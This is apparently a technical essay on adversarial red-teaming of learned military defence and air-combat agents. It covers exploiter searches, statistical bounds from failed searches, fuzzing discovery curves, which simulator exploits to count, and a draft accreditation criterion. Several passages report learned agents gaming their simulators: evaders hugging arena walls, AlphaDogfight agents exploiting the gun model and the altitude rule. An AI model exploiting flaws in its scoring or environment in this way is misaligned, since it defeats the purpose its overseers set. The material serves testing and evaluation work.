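With one sample and outside knowledge, the exploiter did worse against the search-assisted agent than an ordinary copy of that agent would have. A tester could easily have reported the agent as unexploitable at that point, but with four samples the exploiter had a clear advantage.

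The second row shows no sign of levelling off. Each doubling of the number of samples added about nine points, so the result with four samples is a poor estimate of what a larger search would find. For the first agent, access to the target's networks mattered even more than the number of samples. An exploiter with access did better with one sample than an exploiter without it did with four. When a search fails, testers should therefore report its budget, its starting point and what the exploiter knew about the system. They should also run the search at several budgets to see whether the damage is still increasing.

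### What a certificate would require

Testers would not need to judge the quality of a search if they could prove that no opponent does much more damage than the worst one found. Such a proof has to cover both parts of the split that Wang and colleagues make in *Virtual Double Oracle*. For a pair of strategies, one for each player:

```
exploitability in the full game
  = exploitability within the discovered population
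    + discovery gap
```

More computation reliably reduces only the exploitability within the discovered population. Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on this exploitability that shrinks as the algorithm plays more rounds, provided that adding new strategies doesn't disrupt the existing mixture too much. If scores run from −1 to 1, the larger population has 50 policies and the constant in their condition is 1, the bound is 0.02 after a million rounds. The discovery gap could still be large, because the bound covers only the policies in the population.

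An exact best-response calculation shows whether any gap remains. Wang and colleagues could use this check in Kuhn poker, where their method needed about 20 best-response calculations to find a population good enough for essentially perfect play, and an older method needed about 55. Without an exact check, a researcher who stopped both methods after 30 calculations could not have known that only one had found such a population.

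An approximate best response can also provide a certificate if its error has a proven limit. In the depot example, a defender tosses a coin to choose which side to guard, and the best response destroys 3 trucks on average. Suppose a search finds an attacker that strikes the north 80% of the time and the south 20%. This attacker destroys 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 2.7 trucks on average. If testers can prove that no attacker beats this one by more than 0.5 trucks, the true worst case is at most 3.2 trucks.

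```
true worst loss ≤ worst loss found + proven error
```

For a pair of strategies, the errors of the two best responses add up in the same way. This follows from the definition of exploitability.

Without the proven error, 2.7 is only a lower bound. A strike can destroy at most the six trucks on the north side, and no other upper limit remains, so the worst case could be anywhere from 2.7 to 6.

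In a small game, software can prove an error limit by searching most of the game tree and assuming the worst about every branch it skips. In a large combat simulation, it would have to skip nearly all of the branches, and assuming the worst about them would give a limit close to total defeat. Reinforcement learning produces a policy and an estimate of its score, but no limit on how much better another policy might do. Results from card games don't provide that limit either, because an exploiter that finds 95% of the weakness in Goofspiel might find only 10% of it in an air battle.

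Combat simulations also break the assumptions behind the proofs. Wang and colleagues assume exact scores and two players with opposite interests, and say their guarantees don't cover noisy estimates. A simulator with random events gives only noisy estimates. Li, Schultz and colleagues say that methods designed to minimise exploitability typically don't scale to games with many players or complex combinations of actions, a description that fits drone battles.

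### What a clean record can establish

Statistics can still limit some kinds of doubt. Suppose a system loses none of n independent engagements. At 95% confidence, the highest loss rate p that is still compatible with this result satisfies:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05,   so   p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

If a system gets through 300 engagements without a loss, the 95% upper confidence bound on its loss rate is about 1%, because a system that lost 1% of the time would have such a run only about 5% of the time.

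That limit applies to the opponents in the test, in the proportions the testers used. If the 300 engagements consisted of six against each of 50 opponents, the system's loss rate against any one of them could still be as high as 39%. To lower that limit to 1% for each of the 50, the testers would need about 300 engagements against each, or 15,000 in total. For an opponent outside the test, the limit stays at 100% however many engagements they run.

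The same formula works for searches. Each trial is a complete attempt to train an exploiter, and a success is an exploiter that does more than a set amount of damage.

| Independent searches, all unsuccessful | Highest chance of success per search, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A single failed search proves almost nothing, because even a procedure that finds an exploit 95% of the time still fails 5% of the time. If 20 searches all fail, testers can say with 95% confidence that the procedure's success rate is below about 14%. They need 59 failures to bring that bound down to 5%. If each search takes two weeks on a large computing cluster, few programmes will be able to run 59.

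Even after 59 failures, we have measured the search procedure's chance of success against this system, not the chance that the system has an exploit. The defence system described earlier fails only against one sequence of twenty manoeuvres, each chosen from four. An exploiter that starts with random moves and gets no reward until it completes the sequence has about a 1 in 110,000 chance of finding it in ten million engagements. All 59 searches would almost certainly fail even though the exploit exists, and the 5% limit on the procedure's chance of success would still be correct.

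### Why twenty searches can amount to one

The formula assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that one failure does not make another more likely. Twenty runs of the same algorithm with different random numbers may satisfy this if testers only want to predict further runs of that algorithm. Usually, though, they want to predict the searches an enemy might carry out. For that purpose, runs that share an algorithm and a starting point are not independent, because they can all fail for the same reason.

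In the last example, every run fails because the exploiter gets no reward before the final manoeuvre. Similarly, more runs of the first Go search would have measured its win rates of 20% and 40% more precisely, but they would probably not have come near the 90% that staged training reached.

Suppose testers run four algorithms five times each, and the five runs of any one algorithm always succeed or fail together. If all 20 runs fail, the testers have only four independent results, so the limit is 53% instead of 14%. If all 20 runs use one algorithm, they have one independent result and the limit is 95%. Real runs are rarely so closely linked, so the correct figure lies in between, but testers usually don't know where.

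Testers can reduce the risk that every search fails for the same reason by varying how the searches are done. Changing only the random numbers helps least. Some exploiters could start from random play, some from recorded tactics and some from an attack that worked against an earlier version of the system. Others could be rewarded for partial progress, such as drawing an interceptor away from the depot. A team of human pilots could also search separately.

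Language models may make it easier to vary the algorithm itself. When Li, Schultz and colleagues had them write game-playing programs, separate runs produced quite different mathematical rules for exploring moves and updating estimates. The new search procedures beat most of 15 established ones. A failed search can therefore go out of date even if the system under test never changes, because an enemy may later have a better algorithm. However, all the new procedures fill in the same template for searching a tree of moves, so they may miss the same exploits.

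#### Planting flaws

Testers of autonomous systems could check the search more directly by planting flaws for it to find, as software testers do to measure mutation adequacy. They would retrain copies of the defence system so that each has a known weakness, such as ignoring drones that approach behind a hill. People who haven't been told what the weakness is would then run the usual search against each copy.

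A failed search is stronger evidence that a system has no serious flaw when the same search finds more of the flaws that testers plant. Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that the real system has a serious flaw, and the search would find real flaws as often as planted ones. A failed search lowers that chance to about 9% if the search finds 90% of planted flaws, but only to about 47% if it finds 10%.

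Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, because the testers have to think of them first. Older versions of the system with real, known exploits would be a better check, as long as the search doesn't start from those exploits. If the search misses a known exploit in an older version, its failure to find one in the current version offers little assurance.

### Discovery curves from software testing

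Testers can also plot a discovery curve, which shows the number of distinct findings against the effort spent searching. A curve that is still climbing means the search is unfinished, but one that has gone flat is harder to interpret.

Software testers face this problem in fuzzing, where a program called a fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs for another program and checks whether any make it fail. In *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme describes meeting a security company whose fuzzer could be used to certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much risk could remain, and individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

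Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, proposes a better rule, borrowed from ecology. An ecologist who collects insects in a forest never finds every species, but the rare species in the sample are a clue to how many are missing. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up at all. For software, each input is like an insect, and a species can be any distinct behaviour, such as the path that the input takes through the program's code. The Good-Turing estimate is:

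```
chance that the next input shows a new behaviour
  ≈ (behaviours seen exactly once) / (inputs tried)
```

If no input has caused a failure so far, the estimated chance that the next input will reveal a new behaviour is an estimated upper limit on the chance that it will cause a failure, because a failure would be a new behaviour.

Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on a widely used image-processing library for a week. The table gives the figures for the first day.

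| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of all reachable paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

The last row, which is the figure AFL normally displays, is misleading. It makes the search look nearly finished at 12 hours and productive at 24 hours, even though new paths had become much rarer by the later time.

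The estimated share of paths found is less reliable because it depends on an estimate of the total number of paths. To estimate that total, researchers square the number of paths seen exactly once, divide by twice the number seen exactly twice, and add the result to the number found. The estimate was about 6,370 paths at 12 hours and about 5,200 at 24 hours, fewer than the 5,392 that AFL had found by the end of the week. Researchers are still examining how far to trust such figures, and *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes a way to check them.

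To apply the method to exploits, testers could count each complete search as a sample and each kind of attack it produces as a species. Suppose 200 searches against the depot's defence produce 12 kinds of attack, four of which appear only once. The estimated chance that the next search will produce a new kind is 4/200, or 2%.

Testers would have to count attacks that fail as well as those that succeed. If they counted only successful attacks and found none, the formula would give zero whether they had run two searches or 200. The estimate also depends on how they define a kind of attack. If they sort attacks only by direction, nearly every kind will soon appear more than once, and the estimate will fall towards zero while many tactics remain untried.

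### When an enemy chooses the attack

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that every sample comes independently from the same distribution. Simple fuzzers that ignore the results of earlier inputs meet this condition. AFL doesn't, because it builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. Böhme found that the estimates still worked reasonably well for AFL, with some exceptions. Ten minutes into the same experiment, AFL's inputs had run 70.5% of the program's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3% because AFL had suddenly reached a large new part of the program.

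Exploiters also adapt and can make the same kind of jump, as the exploiter playing against Slumbot did after somebody made it wait to bet. Treating each full search as one sample avoids some of this problem, but not if each search starts from the results of the last, as in PSRO or league training.

A more serious difficulty is that the 2% describes the tester's own searches. An enemy who finds an attack the tester missed can keep repeating it, and so may use it more than 2% of the time.

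Supporters of the method can reply that the enemy has to find the attack first. Böhme limits the estimate to attackers whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's. The estimate is useful if testers know roughly how much searching an enemy can do. If each of the enemy's searches has the same 2% chance of producing a new kind of attack, 50 searches have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Not every new attack will do serious damage, but a low estimate for one search is much less reassuring when the enemy can search many times.

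The estimate doesn't cover an enemy who uses a different method. Böhme gives the example of a fault in a phone app that appears only when the battery is low. A fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never find the fault, but its discovery curve will still flatten. Similarly, an exploiter whose simulated aircraft can't release decoys will never find an attack that depends on them. The scoring rule can also hide flaws. If it counts only destroyed trucks, testers may not notice an attack that makes the defenders shoot at their own side.

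Böhme also considers the objection that anyone can write a program with a branch that random inputs almost never reach, and replies that typical programs are not like that. This is a reasonable answer for ordinary software, but an enemy looks for whatever is untypical about a system and may have years to find it.

A flat discovery curve is therefore a better reason to change the search method than to stop searching. If 200 searches with one algorithm have stopped producing new attacks, the next 50 should use another algorithm, a different starting point or a wider set of actions. If the new searches quickly find several new attacks, the first curve flattened because the original method had found all it could, and the testers should discard the 2% figure.

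## Which exploits found in simulation should count?

When a search finds an exploit, testers have to decide whether it matters, because a learning algorithm will use anything the simulator rewards. It may win by relying on an error in the terrain model, using information no enemy would have, or attempting a manoeuvre no enemy would risk.

In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the evading drone quickly learned to fly close to the arena's walls, which its pursuers avoided. The researchers added a buffer zone along each wall and penalised only the evader for entering it. In the final tests, they confined the evader to a central block with about 5% of the arena's volume.

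The researchers wanted to study agile flight in open space, and the buffer zone served that purpose. A tester could not so easily dismiss the trick of flying along the walls. Although the walls existed only in the simulator, real interceptors may have to stay clear of buildings or inside a depot's airspace, and an intruder could fly along those boundaries in the same way.

### Restricted exploitability

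The admissible opponent set is the part of the strategy space that testers agree a real adversary could use. Restricted exploitability is exploitability measured against that set alone:

```
restricted exploitability of a system
  = (highest average score any admissible opponent gets against it) − v

v = the value of the full game under perfect play
```

The idea has a precedent in research on attacks that fool machine-learning models. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) defines the set of attacks an adversary would consider under a specific threat model (a statement of what the attacker can do), then approximates the worst attack in that set.

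Suppose testers run an unrestricted search against a frozen system that defends nine trucks. A perfect defender would lose two trucks on average. The testers then add limits on the opponents one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in place. The results below are invented.

| Opponents admitted | Most damaging attack left | Trucks lost | Restricted exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that the simulator allows | Drones fly through a gap in a simulated hillside | 9 | 7 |
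| Those that obey real physics | Attackers always know where every interceptor is | 8 | 6 |
| Those with realistic sensors | Attackers practise on a stolen copy of the defence software | 6 | 4 |
| Those without a copy | Attackers use a blind spot that takes 500 raids to find | 5 | 3 |
| Those with at most 20 raids | Ten drones act as decoys, and the enemy loses them all | 4 | 2 |
| Those that bring most drones home | Massed attack from the north | 3 | 1 |

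The system is the same in every row, but its restricted exploitability falls from 7 to 1. Each figure is correct for its own set of opponents, so a buyer learns very little from one unless the tester also describes the set.

If v stays fixed, exploitability can only fall or stay the same as the set of allowed attackers shrinks. But shrinking the set can also change v. The earlier coin-tossing defender, with six trucks in the north and three in the south, has a worst loss of 3 trucks and an exploitability of 1. If testers allow only attackers that strike the south, its worst loss falls to 1.5. But a perfect defender would then always guard the south and lose nothing, so v falls from 2 to 0. The coin-tosser's exploitability therefore rises to 1.5, even though it loses half as many trucks. Testers can avoid this confusion by reporting the worst loss alongside the limits they placed on attackers.

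### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA's simulated air combat contest of August 2020 shows how hard it can be to agree on which exploits should count. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) reports that an agent built by Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin's agent in the final by 16 kills to 4. Heron's agent then won all five fights against a graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course, call sign Banger, mainly with very accurate gun attacks from the front as the two aircraft first met.

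The simulator made those attacks easier than they would be in the air. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built the Lockheed Martin agent, explain that each agent received its opponent's position, velocity and orientation with no sensor error. The gun fired no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a cone two degrees wide in front of its nose:

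```
damage per second = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

d = distance to the opponent, from 500 to 3,000 feet
```

At 1,750 feet, the cone extends only about 30 feet to either side of its centre line. A real sensor that misplaced the opponent sideways by more than that could have made the agent miss completely. Small differences in aim also mattered between the agents. In *DARPA*, Aviation Week's article on the contest, Heron's lead developer said that its agent won many head-on exchanges with Lockheed Martin's because it kept its opponent in the cone for fractions of a second longer.

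DARPA's programme manager himself raised the possibility of a simulator fault, saying that the AI could have been using "some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered (The Next Web, *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight*, 2020).

The head-on attacks also broke the rules that pilots train under, which forbid passing within 500 feet of another aircraft and limit the angle of gun attacks to 135 degrees, excluding shots from nearly straight ahead. According to Aviation Week, both simulated aircraft routinely broke these limits.

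Excluding the attack for that reason would be a mistake. The training limits exist to prevent accidents and would not apply in combat. Banger said that following them builds habits, which the AI could exploit, and that he would love an autonomous aircraft on his own side to take the same shot at an enemy. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* gives a better reason to exclude it, which is that a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris. That risk would deter many human pilots, but it might not deter a commander with cheap uncrewed aircraft.

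In the last fight, Banger attempted an exploit in the other direction. The simulator counted an aircraft as destroyed if it flew below 1,000 feet, and Heron's earlier agents had done this in almost half of their defensive situations. Banger took the fight down to that height, but Heron had fixed the problem. If the exploit had worked, testers would have needed to check whether the agent would also have hit the ground. They could have done this by lowering the limit to ground level and running the fight again.

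### What the X-62A flights changed

In December 2022, AI agents from four organisations flew the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 with a safety pilot on board, against simulated adversaries with simulated weapons. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulated results.

The aircraft made 21 test flights by September 2023, and developers changed over 100,000 lines of code in that period. It then flew against a crewed F-16. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes nose-to-nose passes as close as 2,000 feet, with no violations of the training rules. Onboard software called safety trips kept the agents within set flight limits. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory says the safety trips let the team update an agent and fly it again within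 hours.

These flights replaced simulated aerodynamics with real flight, but the agent still had perfect information. Gregory Search (2025), in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the agent received data about its adversary directly instead of working it out from sensors. An adversary's state may take fewer than 100 numbers to describe, whereas raw sensor data could arrive at megabits per second. Search, an Air Force test pilot, adds that the X-62A did not deal with contested environments or uncooperative adversaries.

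The flights are therefore good evidence that a learned agent can handle a real fighter in close combat. They don't show whether Heron's winning attack would work, because the agents followed the training rules and never had to find an opponent that was hiding from them or jamming their sensors.

In a later X-62A test, in September 2024, human pilots played the exploiter by trying to push the aircraft past its safety limits while a software filter blended their commands with those of a backup controller. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the filter passed all 14 test points. If a combat aircraft will carry such a filter, testers should include it in the frozen system before they search for exploits. The filter might remove some exploits, such as luring the aircraft into the ground, which would improve the system. Declaring those exploits inadmissible would lower measured exploitability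 by the same amount without improving the system.

### Physics and sensing

Limits based on physics are the easiest to defend, because testers can check them in real flights. Tang and colleagues flew one learned pursuer against one learned evader on real drones ten times, then ran the same pair in simulation from the same starting positions.

| | Simulation | Flight |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time the evader was in view | 63.8% | 64.1% |
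| Standard deviation between runs | 5.6 points | 16.4 points |
| Pursuer's near-top speed | 2.23 m/s | 2.01 m/s |
| Evader's near-top speed | 4.19 m/s | 3.53 m/s |

The averages match almost exactly, but the real results varied about three times as much from run to run. Longer runs usually even out chance, so the real flights, which lasted nearly 90 seconds on average, should have varied less than the simulated runs, which lasted at most 16 seconds. The evader also lost 16% of its speed. The simulator left out air drag, which may be part of the reason.

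At least one trick appeared in both simulation and real flight. In simulation, an evader learned to dash behind a scripted pursuer and exploit the time the pursuer needed to turn. In flight, the evader dashed towards the edge of the arena, reversed and got behind the real pursuer in a similar way. A tester would have been wrong to dismiss the trick as an artefact of simulated physics.

The experiment did not test sensing. Cameras around the arena measured both drones' positions 200 times a second, so neither drone had to find the other with its own camera.

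*Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) argues that more of what an agent learns survives the move to reality when the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons are closer to the real ones. The same should hold for exploits. Perfect information in a simulation can create exploits that no enemy could use, but it can also hide real ones. If the simulation always labels decoy drones for a defence system, a search for exploits will never show that decoys can fool the system. Testers who restrict the exploiter to realistic information should do the same for the system being tested.

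### When the physical world defeats an attack

The strongest evidence for excluding some exploits comes from RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) studied attacks designed to hide objects from AI and found many of them infeasible in military operations.

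In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues designed coloured patterns to stop image-recognition software from detecting a Jeep. Adding the patterns to images digitally reduced detection almost to zero for all three models tested. The researchers then printed the patterns, placed them on and around a real Jeep and filmed it from a drone. Above about 100 feet, the patterns stopped working because the camera could no longer capture them clearly. Surveillance aircraft operate from much further away, and the researchers estimate that a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at such distances.

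The digital version would require access to the defender's computer network, and an enemy with that access could do worse things than hide one vehicle. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) observes that cyber attacks on AI systems are often more practical than mathematical ones, if the attacker can get in.

These attacks on image recognition are not opponent policies, but the lesson also applies to exploiters. An attack that is highly effective in software may fail in the field, where its effect depends on the camera, the weather and the distance between the enemy and the system. Testers can measure how much of the effect remains, as RAND did.

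The study also gives reasons for caution about excluding exploits. It covered only attempts to hide objects, using a few models. For software that recognises speakers' voices, a sophisticated attack reduced accuracy from 82% to 70%, while simply lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32%. A tester who ruled out the first attack as too difficult would still have a vulnerable system. Exclusions may also need to be reviewed within a year, because while the study was under way, other researchers published voice attacks that worked over the air in 70–100% of laboratory trials, which Zhang and colleagues thought might be approaching operational relevance.

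### Knowledge and number of attempts

One possible reason to exclude an exploit is that the enemy could not have known enough about the system to find it. Zhang and colleagues tested how much that knowledge matters, using a simple image classifier that was right 73% of the time without an attack.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the network's internal values | 8% |
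| Training data and network design | 10% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

An attacker who knew nothing about the classifier had to build a substitute to design the attack against, but the attack was almost as damaging as one designed with knowledge of the classifier. In Diplomacy, however, exploiters with access to their target's networks did far better than those without it. Testers therefore cannot assume that secrecy is either worthless or sufficient protection.

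Testers can check whether an exploit depends on inside knowledge by training an exploiter without that knowledge. One team builds an approximate copy of the defence system from what an enemy could observe, and trains an exploiter against the copy. Another team then runs that exploiter against the real system. If the exploit still works, it does not depend on inside knowledge, and testers should not exclude it on those grounds.

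A limit on the number of attempts needs similar care, because finding an exploit can take many more attempts than repeating it. One attack might take 50 failed raids to discover and then succeed every time, while another might be obvious but work only once in 50 raids. At twelve drones a raid, the enemy would use about 600 drones to get a first success with either attack. Each later success would take twelve drones with the first attack and about 600 with the second. Attempts in the enemy's own simulator use no drones, so a limit of 20 raids makes sense only if the enemy has no good copy of the system to practise on.

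### Conditions the enemy cannot choose

Searches for exploits can also vary the scenario. *Adversarial Experimentation in Atlatl* (2025), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, looks for weaknesses in AI agents that play Atlatl, a hex-grid wargame. It tests two scripted agents and a neural network on 20,000 varied scenarios. Each score compares the agent's result with the result when the opposing agent plays both sides, which helps distinguish a weak agent from a hopeless scenario. A second search makes small changes to a scenario and keeps those that hurt the agent's performance most.

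That search reduced performance by up to 65%. The scripted agents failed most when the forces were unequal or the opponent changed, while the neural network was more sensitive to scenario length and unfamiliar terrain. Changes to the terrain near the centre of the map had especially consistent effects.

An enemy can change its tactics and often its numbers, and it may be able to choose where to fight. But it can't change where the hills are, so part of the 65% may be beyond its reach. The weakness still matters if commanders might send the agent to that kind of terrain. Testers should record it as a failure under certain conditions and estimate how often those conditions occur. Such an estimate makes less sense for tactics, because an enemy can change them to exploit the system's flaws.

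### What would an enemy sacrifice?

Willingness to accept losses is the hardest limit to justify. Suppose the enemy loses ten $1,000 drones in the decoy raid and destroys four $100,000 trucks, so it gives up $10,000 of equipment to destroy $400,000 worth. Few commanders would order the same attack if the ten aircraft had pilots. The limit therefore depends on the enemy's equipment, but also on its values, its desperation and the importance of the target, which are much harder to observe.

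The net-carrying drones show how easily a training choice can introduce such a limit. The researchers gave neither side a reward when the other crashed, to encourage real pursuit rather than tricks that force a crash. That is reasonable for training, but a real intruder would benefit if the interceptors crashed. Against the strongest evader, pursuers trained only against a scripted one crashed in 84% of episodes and made a capture in 3.5%. The evader earned no reward for those crashes, and an exploiter that did might cause even more.

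### The case for limits and the case against

People who favour strict limits argue that developers have limited time, and working on impossible attacks leaves less of it for likely ones. Defending against an impossible attack can also make a system worse. In the wind-turbine study, some controllers trained against false sensor readings no longer worked with accurate ones. Zhang and colleagues recommend asking what an adversary can plausibly do, what resources that would take and how the defender could respond, which is sound advice for exploits of any kind.

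The counterargument is that each limit is an assumption about the enemy, and testers ran the search because they did not trust such assumptions. If they exclude every tactic that no analyst has seen, they will have spent heavily on computing only to test against the known threat again. Developers whose system has just failed will also find it easy to believe that no enemy would use the exploit that beat it.

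Evidence about an enemy's equipment is usually better than evidence about its decisions, so testers should be much more willing to restrict what simulated opponents can do than what they choose to do. They should write down the limits before the search for exploits begins, and someone other than the system's developers should decide whether to exclude any exploits after that.

### Sorting the exploits

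Testers could put each exploit they find into one of three classes.

| Class | Evidence required | What testers do next |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator fault | The damage disappears when they correct the simulator | Keep the correction and repeat the search |
| Implausible | The exploit needs a capability or choice that specific evidence rules out | Record the evidence and review it when the threat changes |
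| Real | The exploit works within all the limits | Count the damage in full |

Before classifying an exploit as a fault or implausible, testers should let the exploiter train again under the corrected conditions. An attack that fails when they add sensor noise may work again after a small adjustment, just as new attackers found variations that beat the patched Go programs. Where it is safe, testers should also fly part of the attack, since a flight may support or refute an objection about physics within a day.

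Parts of one exploit may belong in different classes. An enemy with uncrewed aircraft could use the approach in Heron's head-on attack. However, the flawless aim depended on information that real sensors may not provide, and the simulator simplified the gun by leaving out bullets. Testers would replace the gun model, add realistic sensor errors, retrain the agent and see how many fights it still won.

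Some exploits will remain doubtful, and it is safer to count these as real, because ignoring a real exploit can do much more harm than fixing one the enemy could never use. Suppose an exploit would destroy two extra trucks in each of 50 raids, and testers think there is only a 10% chance that the enemy could use it. The expected loss is still ten trucks, so a fix that costs less than ten trucks is worth making.

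Testers should also report the worst loss with and without the implausible exploits. For the nine-truck depot, they would discard the exploit in which drones fly through a hillside. If they think the enemy could steal a copy of the software, the worst realistic exploit destroys six trucks, or eight if they are wrong about the enemy's sensors. A buyer who sees both numbers knows that the two-truck difference depends on a judgement about sensors, and can ask an intelligence analyst how sound that judgement is.

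## Can the measures become an accreditation criterion?

A buyer can accept two figures for the worst loss and a note about sensors, but the official who accredits a simulation has to approve or reject it, preferably by a rule written before the results are in. Diversity and exploitability are appealing candidates for that rule because they are numbers, so an official can set a threshold for each.

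### What the current rules require

The closest thing to such a rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It focuses on supervised learning, in which software learns from examples labelled with the right answers. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, but the department promises to update it once test procedures for such methods mature.

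That had not happened by July 2026. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed the December 2024 version with no changes.

The exclusion matters most for the system under test, which was usually trained by reinforcement learning in the cases discussed here. A learned opponent is part of the simulation, and under the manual, simulations that supplement live data fall under the ordinary accreditation rules, including Manual 5000.102. Those rules are general, however. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that no published procedures or standards yet existed for validating and accrediting machine-learning models.

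Although the manual does not cover reinforcement learning, testers could adapt its treatment of data. The Department of Defense distinguishes four kinds of dataset, and each roughly corresponds to a kind of opponent.

| Dataset | Purpose | Equivalent for opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model | Opponents the system practises against |
| Validation | Tune the settings | Opponents used to decide which version to keep |
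| Test | Give developers and testers a shared measure | Benchmark opponents that both sides know |
| Independent test | Evaluate performance on unseen cases | Held-out opponents |

A held-out opponent is one that testers withhold from developers and use only for evaluation. Under the manual, independent test data must not share any examples with the other three sets, and testers must withhold the data from developers. The data should include both familiar and new kinds of cases, and the set should grow over time. The programme manager and the test organisations jointly appoint a "trusted agent" to help maintain the datasets.

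The manual gives diversity as an example of a measure of test adequacy, but uses the word to mean how much the test data differ from the training data. The measures described earlier compare opponents with one another. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors system has practised only against rock and scissors. A test consisting only of paper would score well on the manual's measure, but would have no diversity on the earlier measures because it contains a single opponent. The manual's measure also doesn't capture whether an opponent is dangerous. A drone that flies in circles may be unlike anything in training and still pose no threat.

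### Where the comparison with test data fails

A classifier that labels 92% of a large held-out image set correctly should do about as well on later images, because they come from roughly the same source. An average score against held-out opponents does not predict later results in the same way, because an enemy chooses its tactics.

The ban on shared examples is also harder to apply to learned opponents than to photographs. Software can check whether two datasets contain the same photograph, but two neural networks may share no internal values and still fly the same decoy attack if a developer trained them the same way from different random starting points. Testers would need to separate opponents by tactic or by origin. If developers have access to one opponent from a training run, the safest course is to treat every opponent from that run as known.

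Unlike most test images, held-out opponents go out of date when the system they test changes. A picture of a tank still shows a tank after developers retrain the classifier, but an exploiter that was the best response to one version of an interceptor may be harmless to the next. A set of old exploiters can therefore become easier to beat without anyone cheating.

The opponents used for accreditation are also hard to keep secret, because developers who receive a recording of a lost engagement can see what the opponent did and train an imitation of it. Withholding the recording would prevent this, but it would leave the developers with little idea what to fix.

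Finally, the Department of Defense wants independent test data to use pre-existing scenarios, such as those written for defence planning. Using them keeps the test close to plausible wars, but also makes it likely to omit attacks that the planners never considered, unless testers let the opponents choose their own tactics within each scenario.

### A draft criterion

The author wrote the draft criterion below as an illustration, and it does not come from an official document. It combines the three views of adequacy because each covers something the others do not. The intended use is to estimate how often one frozen version of an interceptor system stops a raid by up to 12 drones.

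| Requirement | What testers must show | Threshold in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat coverage | A validated opponent for every tactic named in the intelligence agency's threat document | All 9 tactics |
| Diversity floor | Expected cardinality, measured against 20 reference defence systems, with every payoff row scaled to length one | At least 5 |
| Independent search | No admissible opponent found that does much more damage than the worst one in the population | A discovery gap of at most 10 percentage points |

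The criterion includes the threat requirement because a buyer needs to know how the system performs against the enemy's usual attacks, which a search for the worst attack may never produce. But this requirement cannot be the whole criterion. In discussing training data, the Department of Defense observes that many military systems must work in very rare events, for which representative data are not sufficient and may be counterproductive.

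The diversity floor mainly guards against padding the population with near-copies. On the scale in the table, 40 copies of one attack would score 0.98. With 40 opponents and 20 reference systems, the highest possible score is 13.3. A floor of 5 therefore rules out a population of near-copies without requiring every opponent to be unique. The choice of 5 is arbitrary, and testers would have to adjust it after seeing what scores useful populations get.

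The search needs a more detailed specification, because a gap can't be interpreted without knowing how much effort went into finding it. In this example, a team that did not build the system runs 20 searches, five with each of four algorithms. Each search lasts 50 million simulated engagements. If an engagement takes one second on one processor, the billion engagements would occupy 1,000 processors for about 12 days.

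The admissible opponents may use any tactics and up to 12 drones of types the enemy owns, with realistic flight and sensors. The search team also practises against a frozen copy of the system, on the assumption that the enemy could capture one. Before the real search, the team must find most of the flaws that other testers planted in modified copies of the system.

According to the Department of Defense, the existing tools for automated adversarial testing all assume that an accredited simulated environment is available. If testers need an accredited simulator to run the search, they can't wait for the search results to accredit it. They could instead accredit the physics and sensors first, for use in the search, and then the simulation with its opponents, for use in estimating the system's performance.

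### The interceptor that passed two requirements

Suppose the interceptor succeeds in 92% of engagements against a population of 40 opponents, and in 81% against the hardest of them. The population covers all nine named tactics, so it meets the threat requirement, and its expected cardinality of 6.1 meets the diversity floor.

The independent team then finds an opponent that holds the interceptor to 35%. This opponent sends a few drones towards the depot, turns them back as soon as the interceptors launch, and repeats this until the interceptors' batteries are low, then attacks with the rest of the raid. The drones are all types the enemy owns, and the manoeuvre is well within their range. The discovery gap is 81 − 35 = 46 percentage points, far above the permitted 10, so the test fails.

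The average would hardly have shown the problem. If testers add the new opponent to the other 40 and weight them all equally, the interceptor's average success rate falls from 92% to 90.6%. But against an enemy that has found the attack, the interceptor fails in 65 of every 100 engagements instead of 8.

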